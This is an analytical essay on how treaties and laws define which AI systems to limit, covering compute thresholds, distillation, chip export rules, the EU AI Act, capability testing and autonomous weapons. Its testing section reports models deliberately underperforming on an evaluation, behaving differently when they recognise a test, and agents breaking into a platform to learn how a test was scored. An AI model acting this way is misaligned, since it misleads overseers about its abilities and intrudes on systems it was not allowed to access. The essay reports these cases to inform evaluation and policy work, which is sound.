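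Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps, which averages obscure, than about the steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like that could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning. They also accept that their agreement would fail if an entirely different way of building AI succeeded with far less computation. They think the agreement would work if governments adopted it soon, but less well the longer governments waited.

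Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provided new evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He credited most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and added that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. This complicates enforcement, because outsiders who misjudge the size of a well-known company's runs would do no better with a secret one, although an inspector with access to the chips and the code could.

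On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A reply pointed out that Kaplan had written "most", so the largest models may well have used more. The news is worse for higher thresholds. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still 90 times the largest that the MIRI draft would allow, but it falls below the threshold in California's law.

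### California's line and who can move it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, unlike the MIRI draft, expressly counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer toward that total. The law bans nothing, but it requires developers above the threshold to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York uses the same threshold, while the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry systemic risk (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

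The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold predates the law. President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. President Trump later revoked the order. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since October 2023, a developer could match a 10²⁶ run of that year with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026, or about 3 × 10²⁴ if it has improved threefold a year. At either rate, the threshold no longer marks the level of capability it did when officials chose it.

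Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the computing threshold still has some duties, but it must publish transparency reports only for new models above the threshold and substantial modifications of them. By Kaplan's figures, Anthropic could have released leading models in 2026 without having to publish a report on each.

The legislature foresaw some of this and, in SB 53, required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department can only recommend, so the threshold stays the same until the legislature passes another law. State officials have meanwhile proposed relying less on the threshold. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for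 all AI companies.

Officials under the MIRI draft could act much faster. They would test newly trained models to learn what each amount of computation could now produce, and use the results to propose new limits. In an emergency, the director-general of the technical body could change a FLOP threshold or the 16-chip limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body would not have to wait for the agreement's review conferences, held every three years.

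This is extremely quick by treaty standards. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months to add four entries to a schedule. But either leading government could block a tighter limit by withholding approval, and a government that had just found a more efficient method would have the most reason to.

### What the count misses

A model's own training run can be a poor guide to the computation behind its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples generated with the help of its much larger R1. One of them started from a 32-billion-parameter model by Alibaba, another Chinese company. DeepSeek reported that it solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on an American mathematics contest, against 79.8 per cent for R1. If the examples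 averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took:

6 × 32 billion × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the amount at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring, and less than a hundredth of its limit on post-training. Training Alibaba's original model took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could have trained it under the agreement. But the draft lets people keep using existing models, so they could continue to distil those models into one another. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with distillation by also covering models distilled from a covered one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

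A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem. A model might try a thousand approaches and keep the best, which can use a thousand times as much computation per answer but adds nothing to the training total. Scher and colleagues recognised OpenAI's "o-series" models, which reason at length before answering, as an early sign of this change. They wrote that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control running models as well as training them. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do either. By late 2026, companies were trying to automate AI research, and California's officials were asking for power to cap it.

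Splitting an illegal training run across several sites would make it harder to detect. The run would still be illegal, because the MIRI draft counts the whole run and treats chips as one cluster if they work together over a network. Suppose a government hid 1,500 H100s in 100 buildings, with 15 in each. If they worked as efficiently as chips in one room, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. If slow connections between the buildings made them ten times less efficient, they would need eleven weeks. The chips would cost less than $50 million, which is little for a government, and no building would hold enough to require a declaration.

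A threshold for single training runs misses small runs and the many experiments that never become a product. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would therefore limit the share of a company's total computation that goes to making models more capable, with an independent auditor checking its accounts. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but they think this is probably not enough by itself. The auditor would also have to judge what each piece of work was for, and part of the appeal of counting FLOP was to avoid that judgment.

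### Chips designed to meet the rules

American export controls on AI chips show what companies do when a rule depends on a number. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. The chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it worked with, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and its score for speed was:

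312 × 16 = 4,992

By November NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not apply to it. NVIDIA later made the H800 by slowing data exchange on the faster H100 in the same way. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, working hard to get around the slower connections. Scher and colleagues use V3 as an example of the state of the art when they explain their ban.

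In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on connections, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also added a measure of speed per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. One tier of the new rule began at a score of 2,400, and NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but moved data to and from its memory faster, which helps in running a model. The government required licences for it in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

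NVIDIA openly complied with the rules as written. The 2022 rule was easy to design around because it restricted only chips that met both conditions. NVIDIA could avoid it by reducing the less important quality and keeping all of the more important one. A rule based on arithmetic speed alone would have covered the A800. The H20 is a fairer test of a well-chosen number. In that case the limit partly worked, since Chinese buyers got a chip that was much worse for training, but the rule did not cover a use that had become more valuable since officials chose the measure.

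The US government took a year to revise its rule, even though it could act alone. Two rival governments would have to agree on a revision, possibly while one of them was benefiting from the gap.

### Using the number as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the regulation of AI, argued in 2024 that regulators should use training computation as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what to require. A filter doesn't have to measure danger exactly, and regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. This is a reasonable defence of a law like California's against much of the criticism above. It supports the MIRI draft less well, because under that draft a run's legality depends only on how much computation it uses.

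It is acceptable for a filter to catch harmless models if examining them takes little effort. Missing dangerous models is a serious problem because nobody then examines them. Kaplan's figures suggest that a filter at 10²⁶ now misses some of the most capable models, and distilled models can fall below a much lower threshold. Regulators would therefore have to lower the threshold regularly, and each time more developers would have a reason to object.

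On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks said that leading models used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and that the rule could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. Kaplan's statement four days later weakened the first point, since most of the year's Claude models had used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The second point depends on what the law would require of small companies. A revenue test like SB 53's would help, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

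A limit based on a different measure might need changing less often. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Better algorithms would let companies reach that level with less computation, but the level itself would stay the same. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

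The smallest group of chips that inspectors can find limits how far a treaty can usefully lower its threshold. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track a data centre of that size. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a four-month run reaching the same capability would need about 280 chips after two years and fewer than 100 after 2.6 years. Governments could still lower the threshold then, but they would have little idea whether anyone was obeying it. The MIRI draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because its thresholds could last for decades only if that ban worked.

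## Capability definitions: limiting AI by what it can do

A capability definition identifies which AI systems to limit by what tests show they can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which weakens a FLOP threshold but not a capability definition. A model that can break into a bank's network has that ability whether its developer used 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. But drafters have to name the ability, and inspectors need a way to measure it.

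### What "superintelligence" covers

Scher and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that perform at a human level across all cognitive domains. Taken literally, "all" would exclude a system that surpassed people at everything except writing poetry.

MIRI's other draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is closer to what the drafters fear, but whether a system meets the definition depends partly on the world's defences. Better vaccines and sturdier power grids could mean that the same model no longer meets it. Nobody could prove that a system met the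 definition unless a catastrophe occurred.

Companies have mostly compared AI with human workers. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI for their contract as the point when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check this figure, but a company could keep a very powerful system off the market and earn nothing from it. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

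*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a scale of AI capability. A "competent" AGI would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while a superintelligence would outperform everyone. Drafters could set a limit at a level on such a scale, but they would still have to agree on the tasks.

The White House uses "superintelligence" far more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", including a spam filter. In early December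 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and under the order's definition his ban would cover spam filters too.

The order leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the adviser had 60 days, which put the deadline at 28 November. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for models at or near superintelligence. With usage this unsettled, a treaty that limited "superintelligence" without defining it would invite the kind of dispute that followed the ABM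 Treaty.

The American definition may also fail to cover some of the most advanced systems. If a system pursued a goal that nobody gave it, which is the case MIRI fears most, its developer could argue that its objectives were not "human-defined". The EU's definition of an AI system, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, avoids this problem by covering "explicit or implicit objectives".

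The table applies four of these definitions to four systems, two of them imaginary.

| Definition | Spam filter | Leading model of late 2026 | System superhuman only at designing viruses | System better than people at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order's "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people set its objectives |
| OpenAI's AGI | No | Disputed | No | Yes, if it is highly autonomous |
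| Scher and colleagues' superintelligence | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Tentative Draft*'s superintelligence | No | Probably not | Only if it could also plan and carry out an attack | Probably |

The virus designer might be the most dangerous of the four if misused, but definitions based on general ability don't cover it. A treaty concerned with biological attacks would need to name virus design separately.

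### The EU's mixed design

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". To identify them it combines a capability test with a number. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages, which carry the law as it stood in July 2026, set out the procedure:

1. **The legal test.** A model belongs in the systemic-risk group if it has "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu.
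2. **The presumption.** The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.
3. **The notice.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that this can be before training ends.
4. **The rebuttal.** The developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the group.
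5. **Designation.** The Commission can also add a model that no developer has reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.
6. **Updating.** The Commission can change the number, or add benchmarks, through a "delegated act". This takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months.

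This design handles error better than a bare threshold does. The developer of a harmless model above 10²⁵ FLOP can use the rebuttal to have it exempted, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below that threshold. The burden of proof is on the developer, who knows the most about the model. The arms treaties usually put that burden on other governments, even though they had the least information.

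The definition of high-impact capabilities cannot become obsolete, because its threshold rises whenever a company builds a better model. However, it ranks models without measuring how dangerous they are. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one then pulls ahead, on a strict reading only the leader has high-impact capabilities, though the other four models are no safer than before. The Act's definition of systemic risk, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to harm, including foreseeable effects on public health and safety. But it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so it solves only part of the problem.

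As companies spend more on computing, unremarkable models pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update.

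The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A note by the Council of the European Union records that Parliament voted for it on 16 June. The regulation postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left the 10²⁵ threshold and the procedure for changing it as they were. The Commission has not yet used its power to change the threshold, although member states have asked it to and the procedure is easy, and a quick procedure doesn't help much if officials can't agree whether to raise or lower it.

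The capability test is also unfinished. The Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without specifying them. It became law before the Commission's research centre published an outside study on the question, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). By October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

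Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able under the EU AI Act to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). With so few staff, the Commission will probably rely on the FLOP count and the companies' own reports for most models.

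### Testing whether a model has crossed a line

Cybersecurity offers the best example so far of outsiders testing a capability line. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous ability. In its 2025 version, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI has given this rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

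The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models broke in without help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating.

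That conclusion is reasonable, but the result depended on the test conditions. The institute turned off the models' safeguards and had no defenders responding to the attack, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. Turning off the safeguards makes sense when testing what a model can do, since a thief could remove them. The lack of defenders matters more, because a real company might notice an intruder.

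A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. Once a model has broken into a hardened network, nobody can plausibly claim that it lacks the ability. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. Suppose that a model would succeed in 14 per cent of attempts, and testers run it 20 times. The chance that it fails every time is:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Twenty failures would therefore be just enough for the testers to rule out a success rate of 14 per cent at the usual standard of confidence. An attacker with that success rate would need about seven attempts on average to succeed. Those attempts would cost roughly $1,200 in total at $168 each, the institute's median cost for a run with GPT-6.2 Astra.

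Models can also fail on purpose. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) describes an arithmetic test given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet along with documents stating that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50 per cent. The model did far worse than when a high score had no such consequence. Unlike a warhead, a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK institute had a related problem in October 2026, when it replayed an incident in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved.

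Models may even interfere with the scoring. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Even an honest and well-designed test finds a dangerous ability only after someone has built a model that has it. By then the developer has a file that thieves can copy, and a ban on creating such a model has already failed. The *Tentative Draft* would partly address this by letting inspectors ask for copies of a model during training, test them, and pause the run if they saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This would help with abilities that grow gradually. Drafters could also set the legal line well below the dangerous level, as supporters of laser limits suggested for the ABM Treaty, but progress in cybersecurity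 has been fast. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network did so in April 2026, and eight months later two models had beaten its hardest network.

### Why purpose is not enough

A purpose test, like those in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, suits limits on AI misuse because the same model can find software flaws for a company that wants to fix them or a thief who wants to use them. To tell the two apart, officials could use warning signs like those the OPCW's AI experts proposed.

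Loss of control is different because nobody has to intend it. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers do not write a model's behaviour by hand, and that nobody can directly adjust a model to give it a particular goal. A company that wanted only to cure cancer might build a system it couldn't control. A purpose test would allow its work until it went wrong, much as the Biological Weapons Convention allows a laboratory to make mirror bacteria for peaceful research.

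The *Tentative Draft*, like MIRI's other draft, responds by presuming the purpose of any unauthorised run above its limits. It lets governments act against such projects with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, provided the response is necessary and proportionate. A company that merely miscounted its FLOP would have no clear right to rebut the presumption, though it would have one under the EU's Act.

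The EU relies heavily on stated purpose in another part of the same Act. The Digital Omnibus revised the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. In the official text on EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce certain risks. This gives companies certainty about their duties, but the same approach would not work in an arms agreement. Under such a rule, Iraq could have made its growth medium lawful by declaring that it was for hospitals.

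### Weapons that select their own targets

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for mines, blinding lasers and other arms. The convention's expert group has used draft text that defines these weapons by function, in substance as weapon systems that can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening in those tasks.

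This wording does not mention AI or any other technology, so it should last. It also covers some old weapons. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. Few governments want to ban it, so a treaty would need a further test to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, such as whether they attack people.

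The definition's weak point is that even brief human intervention puts a system outside it. If software picks 200 targets a day and an officer approves each one after looking at it for ten seconds, the system falls outside the definition, although the software has made most of the decision. A treaty could require "meaningful" human control, but governments would then argue about what "meaningful" means.

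The convention's review conference in November 2026 settled none of this. At its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference works by consensus, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the two governments weakened the text. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final text became a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed.

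*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate for a binding agreement. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. The November talks stopped because Russia objected to negotiating rules at all, not because of the definition, so better wording would probably not have changed the outcome.

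### Waiting for harm

Some American proposals use harm, or the risk of it, to trigger their rules. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition mainly determines what companies must assess and report.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This harm-based test is less demanding than ENMOD's, under which a victim usually has to wait for the damage. It would also have protected companies from a government that wanted to suppress a model for political reasons.

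"Imminent" is the hardest part of the test to satisfy. If the government had gone to court over GPT-6.2 Astra with the UK institute's results, it could have proved that the model could break into a hardened network. OpenAI could have replied that its safeguards were on and that nobody was about to launch an attack, and it would have had a good chance of winning on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The test suits a threat that builds up visibly, but with a stolen model or one that hides its intentions, a court might have no grounds to act until it was too late.

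### Banning the research

The *Tentative Draft* also tries to stop dangerous systems before anyone can test them, by restricting research. Its categories are broad:

- better methods for creating leading AI models, if they would make models more capable or more efficient
- ways to train models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI "beyond machine learning"
- advances in making or designing AI chips

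Officials would label each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled activities, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

Like the ABM Treaty's phrase "other physical principles", the third category is meant to cover whatever replaces today's technology. It is somewhat clearer than the treaty's phrase, because computer scientists broadly agree on what machine learning is. But it would also restrict a student's hand-written program for solving logic puzzles. Officials could label that work as controlled and then largely ignore it, but they would have to change the definition to leave it unrestricted.

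The wording also has a gap, because the draft's definition of methods for creating leading models excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts. If a researcher looked for better ways to organise a thousand copies of an existing model into a team, none of the listed categories would clearly apply. The treaty's general ban on seeking superintelligence "by any means" might cover the work, but a government would then have to argue that the researcher was seeking superintelligence.

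The draft's 30-day emergency procedure for changing FLOP thresholds can also be used to correct the boundaries of restricted research quickly, though in this version a 15-member council would decide by majority vote whether to keep a change. Because the draft also requires governments to punish people who do restricted research, a scientist's legal work might become a crime from one day to the next. The American judges who narrowed the chemical weapons law in the Bond case would probably resist that.

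Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring people as well as chips. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a huge budget, which the draft cites as some reassurance that the task is manageable. But many more people could contribute an idea, and AI systems increasingly do such research themselves.

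Keeping ideas secret is harder still. US law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret since 1946, no matter who comes up with them. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

### When a limit should end

Drafters also need a condition for lifting the limits, which must describe what people would have to be able to do before building superintelligence was safe. Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement in force until then, potentially for decades. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Neither text contains a test that an inspector could apply, and nobody yet knows how to show that such a system is safe.

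An agreement could postpone the question if the parties couldn't yet answer it well. They would set the limits for a fixed number of years and create a new organisation at the start. When the period ended, that organisation would specify the conditions for safe development, using what researchers had learned in the meantime. A country could withdraw before then only in extraordinary circumstances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly like this. Its parties met in 1995, 25 years after it took effect, and decided to extend it indefinitely.

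The parties would still need to agree at the outset on what happens if the organisation reaches no decision. If the limits then lapse, a government that expects to win a race has a reason to block every proposal, and if they continue, so does a government that wants them to be permanent. Statement D of the ABM Treaty left the same kind of question open.

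## What research on law and treaties says about general and specific wording

Negotiators who postpone a hard question, as the ABM Treaty's drafters did with Statement D, save themselves work but leave it for whoever applies the text. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, explains this trade-off by comparing rules, which take more work to write, with standards, which take more work to apply. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as when they set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a judge or official decides what counts as excessive afterwards.

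The better choice therefore depends on how often someone will have to apply the law. Suppose that experts need 400 days to write a rule but only 40 to write a standard, and that each case then takes 1 day under the rule and 10 under the standard. The rule becomes cheaper after:

(400 − 40) ÷ (10 − 1) = 40 cases

The argument for a standard is stronger when cases vary. If the cases were of five kinds, each needing its own rule, drafting would take 2,000 days, and the rules would save that much time only after about 218 cases. Technological change also strengthens the argument, because it shortens a rule's useful life. At 15 cases a year, a single rule that lasted ten years would cover 150 cases and be well worth writing, but one that new technology made obsolete in two years would cover only 30.

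Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards depends on when someone decides what the law means, so it does not quite match the distinction between technology-specific and technology-neutral wording. ENMOD's area test names no technology, but its threshold of "several hundred square kilometres" is close to a rule. The 1972 limit on "heavy" missiles was technology-specific, but it worked as a standard because the text did not define how large a missile had to be to count as heavy.

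### When no court fills in the standard

When a country's courts first apply a standard, their decisions guide everyone who comes later, so the standard gradually becomes more like a rule. This often doesn't happen between states because few of their disputes reach a court.

Arms control affects both sides of Kaplow's comparison between the effort of writing rules and the effort of applying standards. Arms treaties produce few cases, which should favour standards, but a single case can be extremely hard to settle. The argument over testing lasers in space lasted from 1985 to 1993. Rules are also harder to write, because a government may have to reveal what it is developing before it can agree on a numerical limit.

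A standard also makes it easier for a government, which knows its own programme better than anyone else does, to describe that programme in terms that fit the treaty. A numerical limit makes this harder only if other governments can measure what it limits. Russia, for example, could still claim a range of 480 kilometres for the 9M729 missile.

Treaty bodies can do some of a court's work of interpreting general wording. The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have kept its general wording current with little difficulty because they agreed on what it covered. A standard is therefore a better choice for a treaty whose parties meet regularly and still want the same thing from it, but it is riskier for rivals whose aims may diverge.

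### Technology-neutral law and its critics

Lawyers have argued about general wording for decades in fields such as copyright and telecommunications. Governments often present technology neutrality as an obvious principle of good drafting, but Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, objected that they used the phrase in several senses. A neutral law can ignore technology altogether, or it can regulate one technology without favouring any particular way of building it. A computing threshold for AI is neutral in the second, narrower sense because it treats all model designs alike, though it treats computation used to train a model differently from computation used to run it.

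The argument for neutral wording is strongest where amendment is slow. The Dutch constitution used to protect the secrecy of letters, telephone calls and telegrams, which left the status of email in doubt. Parliament tried to update the clause in the late 1990s, but the change did not take effect until 2022. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, used the constitutional secrecy of communications, electronic signatures and the misuse of devices as test cases. He concluded that legislators should avoid naming technologies only to the extent that the law still gives people enough certainty. The right balance depends on how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how open the text is to interpretation. He recommended combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically, an approach close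 to the design of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Neutral wording can leave people unsure how to comply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that a company can easily understand an order to install a named component, but may have to guess which equipment will achieve a required result. Some regulations give examples of technology that qualifies, which helps, but readers can mistake the examples for the limits of the law, as some did with ENMOD's list of earthquakes and tsunamis.

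Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, made a broader attack, aimed at the US Copyright Act of 1976. The Act protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Greenberg, sets out his four objections:

- **Prediction:** Legislators cannot foresee what it will cost to apply an old law to a new technology. They are like a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine.
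- **Penumbra:** General words have a wide area of doubt around them, and legislators may neglect it because they assume that a neutral law needs no updating.
- **Perspective:** Judges disagree about which old technology a new one resembles. The music-sharing services Napster, Aimster and Grokster did much the same thing for their users, but courts found different grounds for holding them liable.
- **Pretence:** Extending old rights to every new technology favours established businesses over newcomers, so the law is not really neutral.

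The objection about doubt applies strongly to treaties, which usually have no judge to reduce it. The objection about prediction is weaker for treaties. Copyright law can do harm by restricting a useful new device, whereas the parties to a weapons ban may want it to cover a new weapon before anyone has worked out the weapon's harms and benefits. But for dual-use technology, including AI, restricting something useful is as real a harm as it is in copyright.

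Greenberg proposed replacing the Act's general rights with specific categories of technology, plus anything "substantively equivalent" to them. An agency would decide which new technologies were equivalent, and most of those that were not equivalent could use copyrighted works for a set fee. Linford answered that this would replace one area of doubt with many, because courts would have to compare each invention with every category. It would also, he argued, move the dispute over which technologies are alike from judges to officials without settling it. He is persuasive on both points. The ABM Treaty used a similar equivalence test, "capable of substituting for", and American officials could not agree among themselves on how to apply it.

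### Old technology inside general words

Wording that mentions no technology can still depend on how technology worked when the drafters chose it. Copyright law, for example, gives authors separate rights over copying a work and performing it in public. The division was fairly clear when people bought records and listened to broadcasts, but one internet transmission can be both a download and a stream, and so involve both rights. Greenberg and Linford call this dependence on older devices a "technological mindset", and Linford thinks specific categories would embed it more deeply.

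Arms limits rely on similar assumptions. Cloud laboratories make it less reasonable to assume that whoever holds a chemical knows its purpose, and distillation makes it less reasonable to assume that a model gets most of its ability from its own training run.

*Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, a 2003 article by Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes two ways new technology can undermine a law. The law may stop achieving its purpose, or people may become unsure whether it covers some new form of conduct. The Versailles limit on warship tonnage failed in the first way, so clearer wording would not have helped. Lasers under the ABM Treaty raised the second problem, and there clearer wording could have helped. Bennett Moses has also argued that no drafting technique can keep a law suited to changing technology, so governments need institutions that revise it.

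People often resolve the second kind of problem by analogy. Crootof and Ard warn in *Structuring Techlaw* that analogies can be dangerous and that early ones can become entrenched. In the INF Treaty dispute over armed drones, each government chose the comparison that suited its case.

Adding a specific rule to a general law can cast doubt on what the original wording covered, and amending the Biological Weapons Convention carries the same risk. Legislators now face this problem with AI. Ordinary defamation law may already cover a chatbot's false accusation, so a new statute about chatbots could raise doubts about whether defamation law covers the next technology, which the statute doesn't mention.

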